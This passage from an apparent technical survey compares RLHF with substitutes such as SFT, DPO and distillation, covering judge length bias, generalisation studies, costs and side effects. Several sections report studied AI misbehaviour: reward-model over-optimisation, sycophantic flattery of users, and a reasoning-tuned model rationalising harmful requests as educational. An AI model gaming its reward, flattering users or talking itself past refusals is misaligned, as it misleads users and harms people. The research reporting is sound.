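Preference training makes answers longer, and judges prefer long answers. In AlpacaFarm, the average answer grew from 278 characters after SFT to 637 after PPO. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each one. Human raters gave this 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), but only because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, without that limit, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% and the PPO model had 44%.

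Later benchmarks adjust for length, which helps but doesn't establish what people want. In the Olmo team's unfiltered data, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of pairs. When the team limited the difference to 100 tokens for conversations, benchmark scores fell, especially in mathematics. But in their own informal trials, they almost always preferred the more concise model, and they released that version. Crowd workers who see each answer once may reward thoroughness that a regular user finds tiresome.

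Agreeing with users may have a similar effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. A judge who sees only the conversation could mistake some of this agreement for helpfulness, but how much it contributes to the win rates is unknown.

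A language model can agree well with human raters and still rank methods wrongly. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But when GPT-4 supplied both the feedback and the judgements, best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. Win rates also showed no sign of over-optimisation, whereas with human feedback they rose and then fell as training went on. They think this is because GPT-4's judgements are far more consistent than people's, so a reward model can learn them with fewer exploitable mistakes. Their noisier pool of simulated judges reproduced the human pattern and ranked methods almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.98.

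Scoring a model with the reward model that trained it is an even worse measure of human preference. In AlpacaFarm, Quark's rewards rose steadily during training, but its answers were no better than those of the SFT model it started from. Several results for the substitutes in earlier sections, including VAR's lead over DPO, rest partly on such scores.

Weak PPO baselines are easier to spot, because a competent PPO run should clearly beat the SFT model it started from, as it did in InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm. PPO did not do so in the summarisation test of Chain of Hindsight, so beating PPO there is little evidence that a substitute matches RLHF. Small differences in score may also be noise. When the Olmo team repeated the same tests on the same model, AlpacaEval scores were among the most variable, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

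Tables that collect results from many papers combine all these problems and can add new ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists scores for nine combinations of method and model side by side. For PPO on Llama 3 8B, it cites the InstructGPT paper, which appeared two years before Llama 3. The citation presumably refers to the method rather than the experiment, so the reader can't tell who ran the experiment or what data and judge they used. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of their five datasets, more than its average lead across all five. The survey nevertheless credits them with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

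### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would resemble AlpacaFarm, but with a modern SFT model, stronger filtering and better controls. Olmo 3 would be a good starting point because its SFT checkpoint is public. A team with no method of its own to promote would collect one set of human comparisons of that model's answers and train a reward model on it. PPO and repeated filtering would then use the same reward model, prompts, number of sampled answers and number of tuning runs. DPO would train directly on the comparisons.

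Nearly every study also lacks a control group whose model is trained only on additional demonstrations, written by skilled people for the same money that the preference comparisons cost. Without this group, an experiment can show that feedback is useful, but not that it is a better use of the money than more good demonstrations.

The team should run every comparison at two or more model sizes, because the ranking of methods can change with size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics, using identical code for every method, and found opposite rankings at two sizes. With 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, the offline method without a reference model, 38.7%. With 7 billion, SFT scored 76.4%, DPO 83.9% and SimPO 85.8%. Formatting explains some of this, and results on human preference may differ, but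 AlpacaFarm's ranking is no safer to rely on because it comes from a single model size. Li also found that none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original, so testing one version of each approach would probably be enough.

People who had not supplied the training comparisons would judge the answers blind, once at their natural length and once with a shared length limit. About 2,400 judgements per pair of methods, not counting ties, would measure a win rate to within 2 points. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for 805 judgements, so at their rates 2,400 would cost roughly $720. Experts would charge much more, but judging would still be a small part of the total cost.

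The team would set its standard before training, as *Is it RL or Data?* did. PPO would first have to beat the SFT model by a clear margin, say 60% to 40%, or the experiment would not be testing RLHF at its best. If repeated filtering then won between 48% and 52% of its comparisons with PPO at every size, it would be a full substitute on human preference. If the model with extra demonstrations also met that standard, developers could do without the feedback as well as PPO.

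## Whether fine-tuning generalises as well as reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of human preference test models on prompts much like those used in training, but users also ask for other things, so a substitute for RLHF has to work well on unfamiliar prompts too. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained models with SFT and RLHF to summarise text and follow instructions, then tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar, but it made the answers much less varied.

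One would expect this loss of variety from the reverse KL divergence in the RLHF objective. In their survey, Chaudhari and colleagues report the same two effects and add that RLHF can damage a model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right.

RLHF's better generalisation may come from training on more prompts rather than from reinforcement learning itself. An SFT model trains only on prompts that have a written answer, whereas an RLHF model also trains on prompts without one. A method that samples and filters answers to those extra prompts would have the same advantage.

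Theory does not settle the matter either. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a generalisation bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ for a reward model that is linear in an answer's features, provided that the data cover the key features. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. Because the bound applies only to RLHF, it cannot show that SFT generalises worse.

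Nearly all later work uses verifiable rewards, which changes the standard from human preference to accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

### The claim that SFT memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of the case against SFT. One of its tasks, GeneralPoints, is a card game in which the model must combine four card values, using each once, to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a jack, a six and two fours, the model can answer 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 in training, but in the test it needs a different answer, such as (11 − 6) × 4 + 4. The other task, V-IRL, is visual navigation.

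When Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a task, SFT models kept applying the rules from training, while models trained with reinforcement learning adapted. The same difference appeared when they changed the visual input instead. However, reinforcement learning started from a model already trained with SFT, and they found that it needed this first stage to stabilise the format of its answers. They were therefore comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

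Huan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with ordinary mathematics problems. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while SFT models often got worse at tasks that involve no reasoning, according to the summary of that study in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025).

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

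Lin and colleagues repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their first SFT models learned from 3,981 single moves on a small grid with one box, always with the commands up, down, left and right. In one test, the prompt replaced these commands with the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the old commands and none with the numbers.

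The researchers then gave the model the prompt with numbers but graded it by the old commands, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still play Sokoban, but it was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had never changed during training, so the model could succeed without using them.

To remedy this, the team used random words for the four directions in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

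| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the problem with instructions but did nothing for harder puzzles, where worked reasoning helped.

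GRPO was a weak baseline in Sokoban. Its reward was 1 when a move matched the expert's, so it also trained the model to imitate, but with less information per example. Even on familiar puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 43% after GRPO. GRPO did better in the card game, where the reward depended on whether the formula worked. On five-card hands, which never appeared in training, Llama solved 37% after GRPO and 23% after the best form of SFT.

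The worked reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had trained on each task with reinforcement learning. SFT caught up only by using examples that reinforcement learning had produced, much as s1 depended on a finished reasoning model. The result for varied commands doesn't have this problem, because an ordinary search algorithm found the moves. The rise from 0% to 89% is good evidence that a narrow set of prompts, not the SFT loss, caused that failure.

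### The dip and recovery in long training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some studies stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions by Qwen3-32B, and tested it repeatedly over eight epochs. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| Test | Before | A quarter of an epoch | One epoch | Eight epochs |
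|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Average length of a science answer, in tokens | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

After one epoch of SFT on mathematics, the model was worse at following instructions and little better at programming, but after eight epochs it had improved at both.

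Some of the dip probably comes from unfinished answers. The tests allowed at most 32,768 tokens per answer, and the average of 23,300 suggests that many answers hit the limit. The model had learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. On one geometry problem, an early version's output repeatedly indicated that it was stuck, but the model never changed its approach and ran out of tokens without answering.

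With the same number of updates, repeating examples helped more than adding new problems. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over the full set did better still.

When Ren and colleagues trained instead on human-written solutions to the same problems, taken from NuminaMath, the programming score fell to 20.4% and the instruction-following score to 52.8%. Many of these solutions are short or skip steps. The training data for DFT also came from a NuminaMath collection, so DFT may have been correcting for poor data as well as for a poor loss.

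The strongest sign of transfer came from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Long solutions to Countdown puzzles contain no mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on them raised the MATH500 score to 91.5% and the programming score to 43.8%. The model seems to have learned to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails.

This transfer has limits. After training on the same mathematics data, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got slightly worse at mathematics, and its science score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. Instruction-following did not always recover either. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B ended at 42.3% on IFEval, down from 55.2%.

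Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT scored 63.3% on science and the better GRPO run scored 51.2%. On AIME 2024, the scores were 66.0% and 19.7%. The untuned model had scored 14.7%, so it had learned very little from GRPO. SFT also used solutions from a model more than twice the student's size. Ren and colleagues say the result does not establish a general advantage for SFT.

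### Weaker refusals after training on reasoning

The same training that improved the model's reasoning also made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies, counting only the worst grade as a successful attack. The success rate rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after it. When the team trained on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, the rate rose only to 23.3%, so the mathematics was not the cause.

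Before training, the model often gave a brief refusal. Afterwards, it tended to begin with a warning, decide while reasoning that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and was treating its own refusal as one. An automatic detector found this kind of rationalising in 6.3% of replies before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. But the detector flags any reply whose reasoning contains more than two of its listed markers, so it is more likely to flag longer reasoning.

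A substitute for RLHF has to teach a model when to refuse, and fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations alone apparently removes some of the refusal behaviour it already has. But the comparison with GRPO did not include a safety test, so reinforcement learning on the same problems might have had the same effect.

### Matching the number of sampled answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that SFT usually gets much less data than RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. GRPO sampled eight solutions to each problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. They averaged each model's scores on twelve tests in other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language knowledge. The untuned model averaged 33.8 and the GRPO model 43.8. The SFT models learned from solutions by the GRPO model, by Alibaba's Qwen3-14B,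 or by both.

| Source of the SFT solutions | About 15,000 solutions | About 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT matched GRPO when given as many solutions as GRPO had sampled, and the mixture scored slightly higher. Hou and colleagues describe the mixture as generalising better than reinforcement learning, but its 0.6-point lead is within the statistical uncertainty, which does not include variation between training runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and led by 0.1 points.

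90% of the best-performing dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. A developer would have to finish GRPO before starting SFT, so this recipe does not replace reinforcement learning. It does show that a fixed dataset can capture most of what the model learned through reinforcement learning. SFT on the Qwen3-14B solutions, which required no new reinforcement learning, finished seven points behind.

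Nearly 99,000 of the 138,000 solutions had the wrong final answer, and SFT trained the model to imitate them as if they were right, yet adding them still improved the average. Two other Qwen models judged the intermediate steps mostly correct in 82% and 91% of a sample. Replacing 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones did not improve results. This counts against discarding wrong answers, as methods such as RAFT do, although a wrong answer to an ordinary question may contain less worth copying.

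Hou and colleagues think that more solutions help because they include rarer methods. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction. With one solution per problem from the GRPO model, 101 of these methods appeared at least 100 times each, and with eight solutions per problem, 132 did. The researchers also prove that, in an idealised model with $K$ correct methods for each question, SFT handles new problems well if the method they need makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data. If the method makes up at most $1/K$, SFT succeeds no more than half the time. For $K=100$, these shares are 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning learns all the methods equally, because the reward is the same for each.

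That last step depends on the idealised model starting out equally likely to use each method. A real model starts out more likely to use some methods than others, and reinforcement learning often widens the gap. The falling Pass@256 in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* is an example.

The choice of problems may also matter. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, study models that handle images and text. They trace part of reinforcement learning's advantage to an implicit filter for problems of medium difficulty, and propose filtering SFT data to close the gap. GRPO has such a filter built in, since it learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. Similarly, when Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that GRPO had never solved from the SFT dataset, scores outside mathematics improved, although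 the dataset shrank by about a third.

### Scores below chance

One set of results in this study looks wrong. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so even a model that had forgotten everything should score about 10% by guessing. The untuned model scored 9.2% and the GRPO model 45.7%, but the model trained on 15,000 Qwen3-14B solutions scored 1.1%. It did no better on a variant of the test, MMLU-Pro+.

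The most likely explanation is that the grading script could not find the answers. Ren and colleagues tested the same untuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, with an instruction to put the chosen letter in a box, and it scored 34.8%. Hou and colleagues used the test's standard template, but their training problems had always included an instruction to box the answer. An SFT model that kept boxing its answers would have failed a test graded on a different format, as would one that ran out of tokens. Continued boxing would be the same failure that Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban, where the model kept using the format it had learned regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

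Leaving out the two MMLU-Pro tests changes the comparison a good deal. These averages are for the smaller SFT datasets.

| Model | All twelve tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, GRPO model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% GRPO model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |

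On the other ten tests, SFT with one solution per problem was already within 0.2 points of GRPO when the data were mixed, and within three points when all the solutions came from Qwen3-14B. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from two tests. The benefit of more data is also less certain than it seemed. If the larger dataset from the GRPO model raised both MMLU-Pro scores to GRPO's level, and the larger one from Qwen3-14B left them near 1%, those two scores alone would account for six of the seven points between the two results.

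GRPO's improvement shrinks too. Its MMLU-Pro score is 36 points above the untuned model's in this study but only 11 above the score Ren and colleagues measured, although their settings differed in other ways. GRPO evidently preserved or improved the model's ability to follow the requested format, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than transferring mathematical reasoning to law or biology.

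### Forgetting

Learning new abilities is different from keeping old ones, and Ren and colleagues criticise many comparisons for mixing the two. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model learning a new task forgets more of its old abilities with SFT than with reinforcement learning, and that the amount of forgetting correlates with how far the model's distribution has shifted. Reinforcement learning shifts it less because the model trains on its own answers.

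The pumpkin question shows why. Suppose the model has a 0.2 probability of answering that the pumpkin bursts, a 0.3 probability of answering that the ball punches a hole, and hedges otherwise, and that a checker accepts the first two answers. The smallest change that makes the model always pass keeps those answers in proportion, at 0.4 and 0.6. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. SFT on demonstrations that all say the pumpkin bursts gives a divergence of $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. If the demonstrations all use a wording that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats. All three models pass the check, but the last has diverged ten times as much as necessary.

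This example does not require reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own accepted answers, as in RAFT, targets the same 0.4 and 0.6 as the smallest shift. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also credit data from the model itself.

But staying close to the starting model is not enough by itself. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that kept either the model's weights or its token probabilities near their original values. The penalties helped with renamed commands, but less than varying the commands did, and they sometimes made the model worse at the original task.

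### Distillation on the student's own text

A newer group of methods keeps the model's own samples and drops the reward. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, which Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab described in 2025, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token of it. The student then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

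where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. This is the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. If the student writes "magnet" with probability 0.3 and the teacher would have given that word 0.001, the term for that token is $\log 300$, or 5.7. Reinforcement learning would give one score to the whole answer and leave the model to find out which word was wrong. Alibaba used on-policy distillation in training its smaller Qwen3 models.

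Self-distillation, which several groups developed in 2026, needs no second model. One copy of the model is given extra information, such as the correct solution, and grades what another copy writes without it. A copy that has been told the pumpkin bursts will assign "magnet" a very low probability, even if it would have written that word without the information.

Hou and colleagues, reviewing this work, describe on-policy distillation as close to SFT in style, but say it causes less forgetting than SFT and uses data and computation more efficiently than reinforcement learning. No checker or reward model marks the answers right or wrong, so these results suggest that the source of the text may matter more than the reward. They are not conclusive, because the teacher's grades are also feedback, and much more detailed than a reward. An outside teacher may also have gained its skill through reinforcement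 learning, in which case the student again benefits from a stage that it skipped.

Jiang and colleagues surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found that developers increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning instead of choosing between them.

### Separating the data from the reward

An experiment could vary the source of the text and the kind of feedback independently. Every model would start from the same SFT checkpoint and see the same problems, with the instructions worded in many ways. One model would train on a fixed set of its own correct answers, and another would sample and filter new answers throughout training. A third would use GRPO with the same checker. A fourth would use self-distillation, so that no model had benefited from reinforcement learning elsewhere. Each would generate the same number of answers.

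If the second and fourth models did as well as GRPO on unfamiliar tasks and the first did worse, fresh samples would be what matters, and developers could get them without reinforcement learning. If GRPO did better than all three, its penalty for bad answers would be the most likely reason. The team would need to test the models throughout training because of the dip that Ren and colleagues found. It would also need to grade each answer for both content and format. The tests should include harmful requests and tasks that the model could already do.

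This would still leave out RLHF. To include it, the researchers would replace the checker with a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers to one kind of request, and have people judge the answers to quite different kinds. Kirk and colleagues asked in 2023 how well RLHF generalises in this way, and the replies to the claim that SFT memorises do not address that question.

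## What the substitutes cost and what side effects they have

A developer might accept a method that generalises slightly worse than RLHF if it needed far fewer resources or had less harmful side effects. Whether a substitute needs fewer resources depends on which ones you count. The table lists what each method needs beyond a pretrained model. "To start" means the method normally begins with an SFT model.

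| Method | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Judge of answers | Fresh samples | Teacher model | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DFT | Yes | No | No | No | Optional | 1 |
| SteerLM | Yes, with scores | No | Score predictor | Optional | Optional | 1 at a time |
| VAR | Yes | For the reward model | Reward model | No | Optional | 1 or 2 |
| RAFT, ReST | To start | For the reward model | Reward model or checker | Yes | Optional | 1 at a time |
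| SPIN | Yes | No | No | Yes, each round | Optional | 2 |
| On-policy distillation | To start | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| DPO | To start | Yes | No | No | Optional | 2 |
| GRPO | To start | For the reward model | Reward model or checker | Yes | No | 1 to 3 |
| PPO | To start | For the reward model | Reward model or checker | Yes | No | Up to 4 |

Having to run four models discouraged many groups from using PPO in 2023, but software has since made this less of an obstacle. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that runs the four as two. The policy and the reference model have the same architecture, so the software keeps the reference model's weights in ordinary memory and swaps them in when training uses them. It does the same with the value and reward models.

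### Where the computing time goes

Reinforcement learning costs more than SFT mainly because the model has to generate answers during training. It generates them token by token, whereas it can process a finished answer in one pass. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that generation took 80% of PPO's training time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) estimates about the same share for GRPO on tasks in which a model issues commands to a computer. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), the share was about two-thirds for a 4-billion-parameter model.

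If generation takes up 80% of training time, a supervised method that generates as many answers as GRPO can save at most 20%, even if every other step takes no time. This limit applies to RAFT, ReST and SuperHF. SFT, DPO and VAR generate nothing during training, which explains most of VAR's four- or fivefold speed advantage over GRPO.

Three studies report the compute used by several methods on similar work. *Olmo 3* covers the 32-billion-parameter Think model. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained small models to pick out what two accounts of an event share and where they conflict. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) covers a 27-billion-parameter model trained to correct itself. The figures are GPU-hours for one training run, on NVIDIA H100s in the first two studies and older A100s in the third.

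| Study | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 9,200 | 1,150 | 112,900 (the later extension alone) |
| Hossain and Karmaker | 11 | 33 | 160–320 |
| *Lifted State Policy Optimization* | – | 1,218 | 2,386 |

Reinforcement learning cost from twice to nearly a hundred times as much as DPO, depending largely on how long the developer kept training. The Olmo team ran its extended reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $226,000, compared with $18,000 for one SFT run. In Hossain and Karmaker's experiments, the cheapest method also gave the largest improvement, perhaps because their training data included a correct answer to every prompt.

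Trial and error adds to these figures. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for SFT, which quadrupled its cost. The first round of reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to instability.

### How much cheaper reinforcement learning has become

GRPO removes the value model, but this does not always save money. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO while varying the number of attempts the model makes before each update. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342), because the value model lets PPO learn more from each attempt. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods scored about the same and GRPO was 18–29% cheaper. They ran each of these settings only once, but the same pattern appeared in mathematics, where they ran each three times. GRPO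 is therefore cheaper for developers who can run many attempts per update, and PPO may suit those who cannot.

Better software has made a larger difference. In 2024, Hu and colleagues made PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model 2.3 times faster than on a rival system that they had tuned themselves, mostly by using a fast text-generation engine and giving the models separate processors. Generation then took about half the total time. *Olmo 3* reports a fourfold speed-up of the team's own reinforcement learning system, and *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports a twofold speed-up from generating new answers while the previous update is still running.

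Some of this speed requires training on slightly outdated samples. *SortedRL* (2026) schedules answers by length so that processors do not sit idle waiting for the longest one. Its fastest version produced 39% more text per second than the baseline, but the version that kept training fully on-policy gained only 8%.

Large developers now run reinforcement learning on a very large scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that used up to 1,920 processors for training and 8,576 for generating text, and handled more than 80 million attempts at tasks. Supervised methods are still cheaper than runs of this size, but a developer with a small model and modest aims no longer has to spend much on reinforcement learning.

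### The price of the data

For small models, human labor costs more than computing. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a preference pair from crowd workers costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on the costs of a 2022 project. It estimates one or two cents for a pair when one open model writes the answers and another judges them. The human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were cheaper, at $0.10 to $0.70 each, and those in AlpacaFarm cost about $0.30 each.

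At these prices, 10,000 human comparisons cost between $1,000 and $15,500. At $2 per GPU-hour, Hossain and Karmaker's GRPO runs would have cost at most about $640, and SFT about $22. At that scale, a team would save more by dropping human comparisons than by dropping reinforcement learning. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) also concludes that annotation costs far more than fine-tuning. It puts a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00, and its inputs imply that training costs about $0.0002 per example, which is more than the figure it prints.

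For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the balance is reversed. Its preference pairs came from models, so computation was probably the larger expense.

RAFT and VAR still need comparisons unless the developer can reuse somebody else's reward model. SFT and SPIN avoid them but need good demonstrations, and a skilled person takes longer to write an answer than to choose between two. The dataset on Islamic ethics, for instance, took seven scholars about a year. Choosing is also slow. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the Skywork data for about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and up to five minutes a pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers need to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, so a new model may need new comparisons.

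Using a teacher model removes most of this expense. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that replacing 500,000 machine-written mathematics solutions would cost about $100. That seems low, because at 500 tokens per solution it implies a price of 40 cents per million tokens. Even at fifty times that price, each solution would cost a cent. Training the s1 model took only about seven GPU-hours because Google had already paid to develop the model that wrote its demonstrations. The largest savings from SFT therefore go to developers who can copy a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have.

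### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Besides reducing variety and weakening refusals, post-training can lead a model to exploit its reward model, invent facts or flatter users. When a model exploits its reward model, which is called over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

Random error in the scores cannot cause this alone. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality and $Z$ the reward model's error, both normally distributed around zero and independent. Among answers with a score of $s$, the average true quality is

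$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is only one point better on average. Half the apparent gain is false, but a higher score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in true quality requires some other kind of error. For instance, the reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. If it learned from ordinary answers that a little caution about the pumpkin is good, it may give its highest score to an answer containing only cautions, which no labeller ever saw.

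For best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Quality peaks at $d=a/2b$. They fitted the formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement, but it reached a slightly higher peak. The same divergence can therefore be safe for one method and harmful for another.

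Under this formula, filtering repeatedly with the same reward model could eventually lower true quality. The following figures use invented values, $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, and assume that fine-tuning perfectly reproduces the best of four answers in each round. True quality is 0.67 after one round and 1.25 after five, which is almost exactly the peak. After ten rounds it falls to 1.01, although the reward model's score is higher than ever. ReST's second Grow step may be a real example of this decline.

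Avoiding a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. DPO follows a similar curve, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* adds that small models are especially prone to learning that longer answers are better. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with independent and normally distributed rewards, that a given number of comparisons limits how much any policy can improve by learning from them, with or without a reward model. The limit exists because the comparisons contain too little information about what people want, so changing the loss does not remove it.

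Fresh comparisons can reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round of new feedback, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. Combining several reward models also reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give lower scores to answers that filtering would otherwise wrongly favour, which significantly improved the summaries chosen by filtering.

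Plain SFT has no score to exploit. A model can overfit its demonstrations, but it has no incentive to search for strange answers.

### Invented facts

A different weakness of SFT is that it trains the model to reproduce a demonstration whether or not the model could have known the answer. Suppose a demonstration gives 440 metres per second as the speed of a ball from a cannon that never appeared in pretraining. The model can lower its loss by memorising the number, but also by becoming more likely to state a precise number whenever someone asks for one. Gudibande and colleagues raised this concern about training models to imitate ChatGPT.

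Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea in 2024. According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models learned examples with new facts more slowly than examples that matched facts they had already learned. Once they had learned the new facts, they could make more mistakes about the old ones.

New facts also seem to interfere with related old ones, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes teaching a model that Bergadena, a made-up city name, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the researchers used codes such as Loc_fcfb42 instead of names, even with many new facts. If the model had only learned to guess, the codes should have done similar harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations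 in LLMs* (2025) found the worst damage when every fact of a given type in the training data was new. The errors then spread to unrelated questions, and the network gave less weight to the name the question was about.

Developers can prevent much of this without giving up SFT. Self-distillation penalises changes in the model's output distribution, which lets the model learn new facts while keeping old ones. If the model doesn't need new facts, freezing some of its parameters also works. *Stick to What You Know* changes the demonstrations instead. Its most effective method removes any claim that the pretrained model cannot consistently recall. Models trained on the rewritten answers invented fewer facts, declined more appropriately when they did not know something, and kept most of their general abilities. Training used the same loss function, so the problem came largely from demonstrations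 that did not match what the model knew.

The third stage of RLHF trains a model on its own answers, so it avoids teaching the model to repeat unfamiliar facts. It can discourage the model from making up facts if raters reward answers that admit uncertainty, as OpenAI's did, but may not if raters miss confident errors.

### Flattery

Preference training tends to produce sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a finding by Sharma and colleagues that the human raters behind HH-RLHF were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become unreliably flattering.

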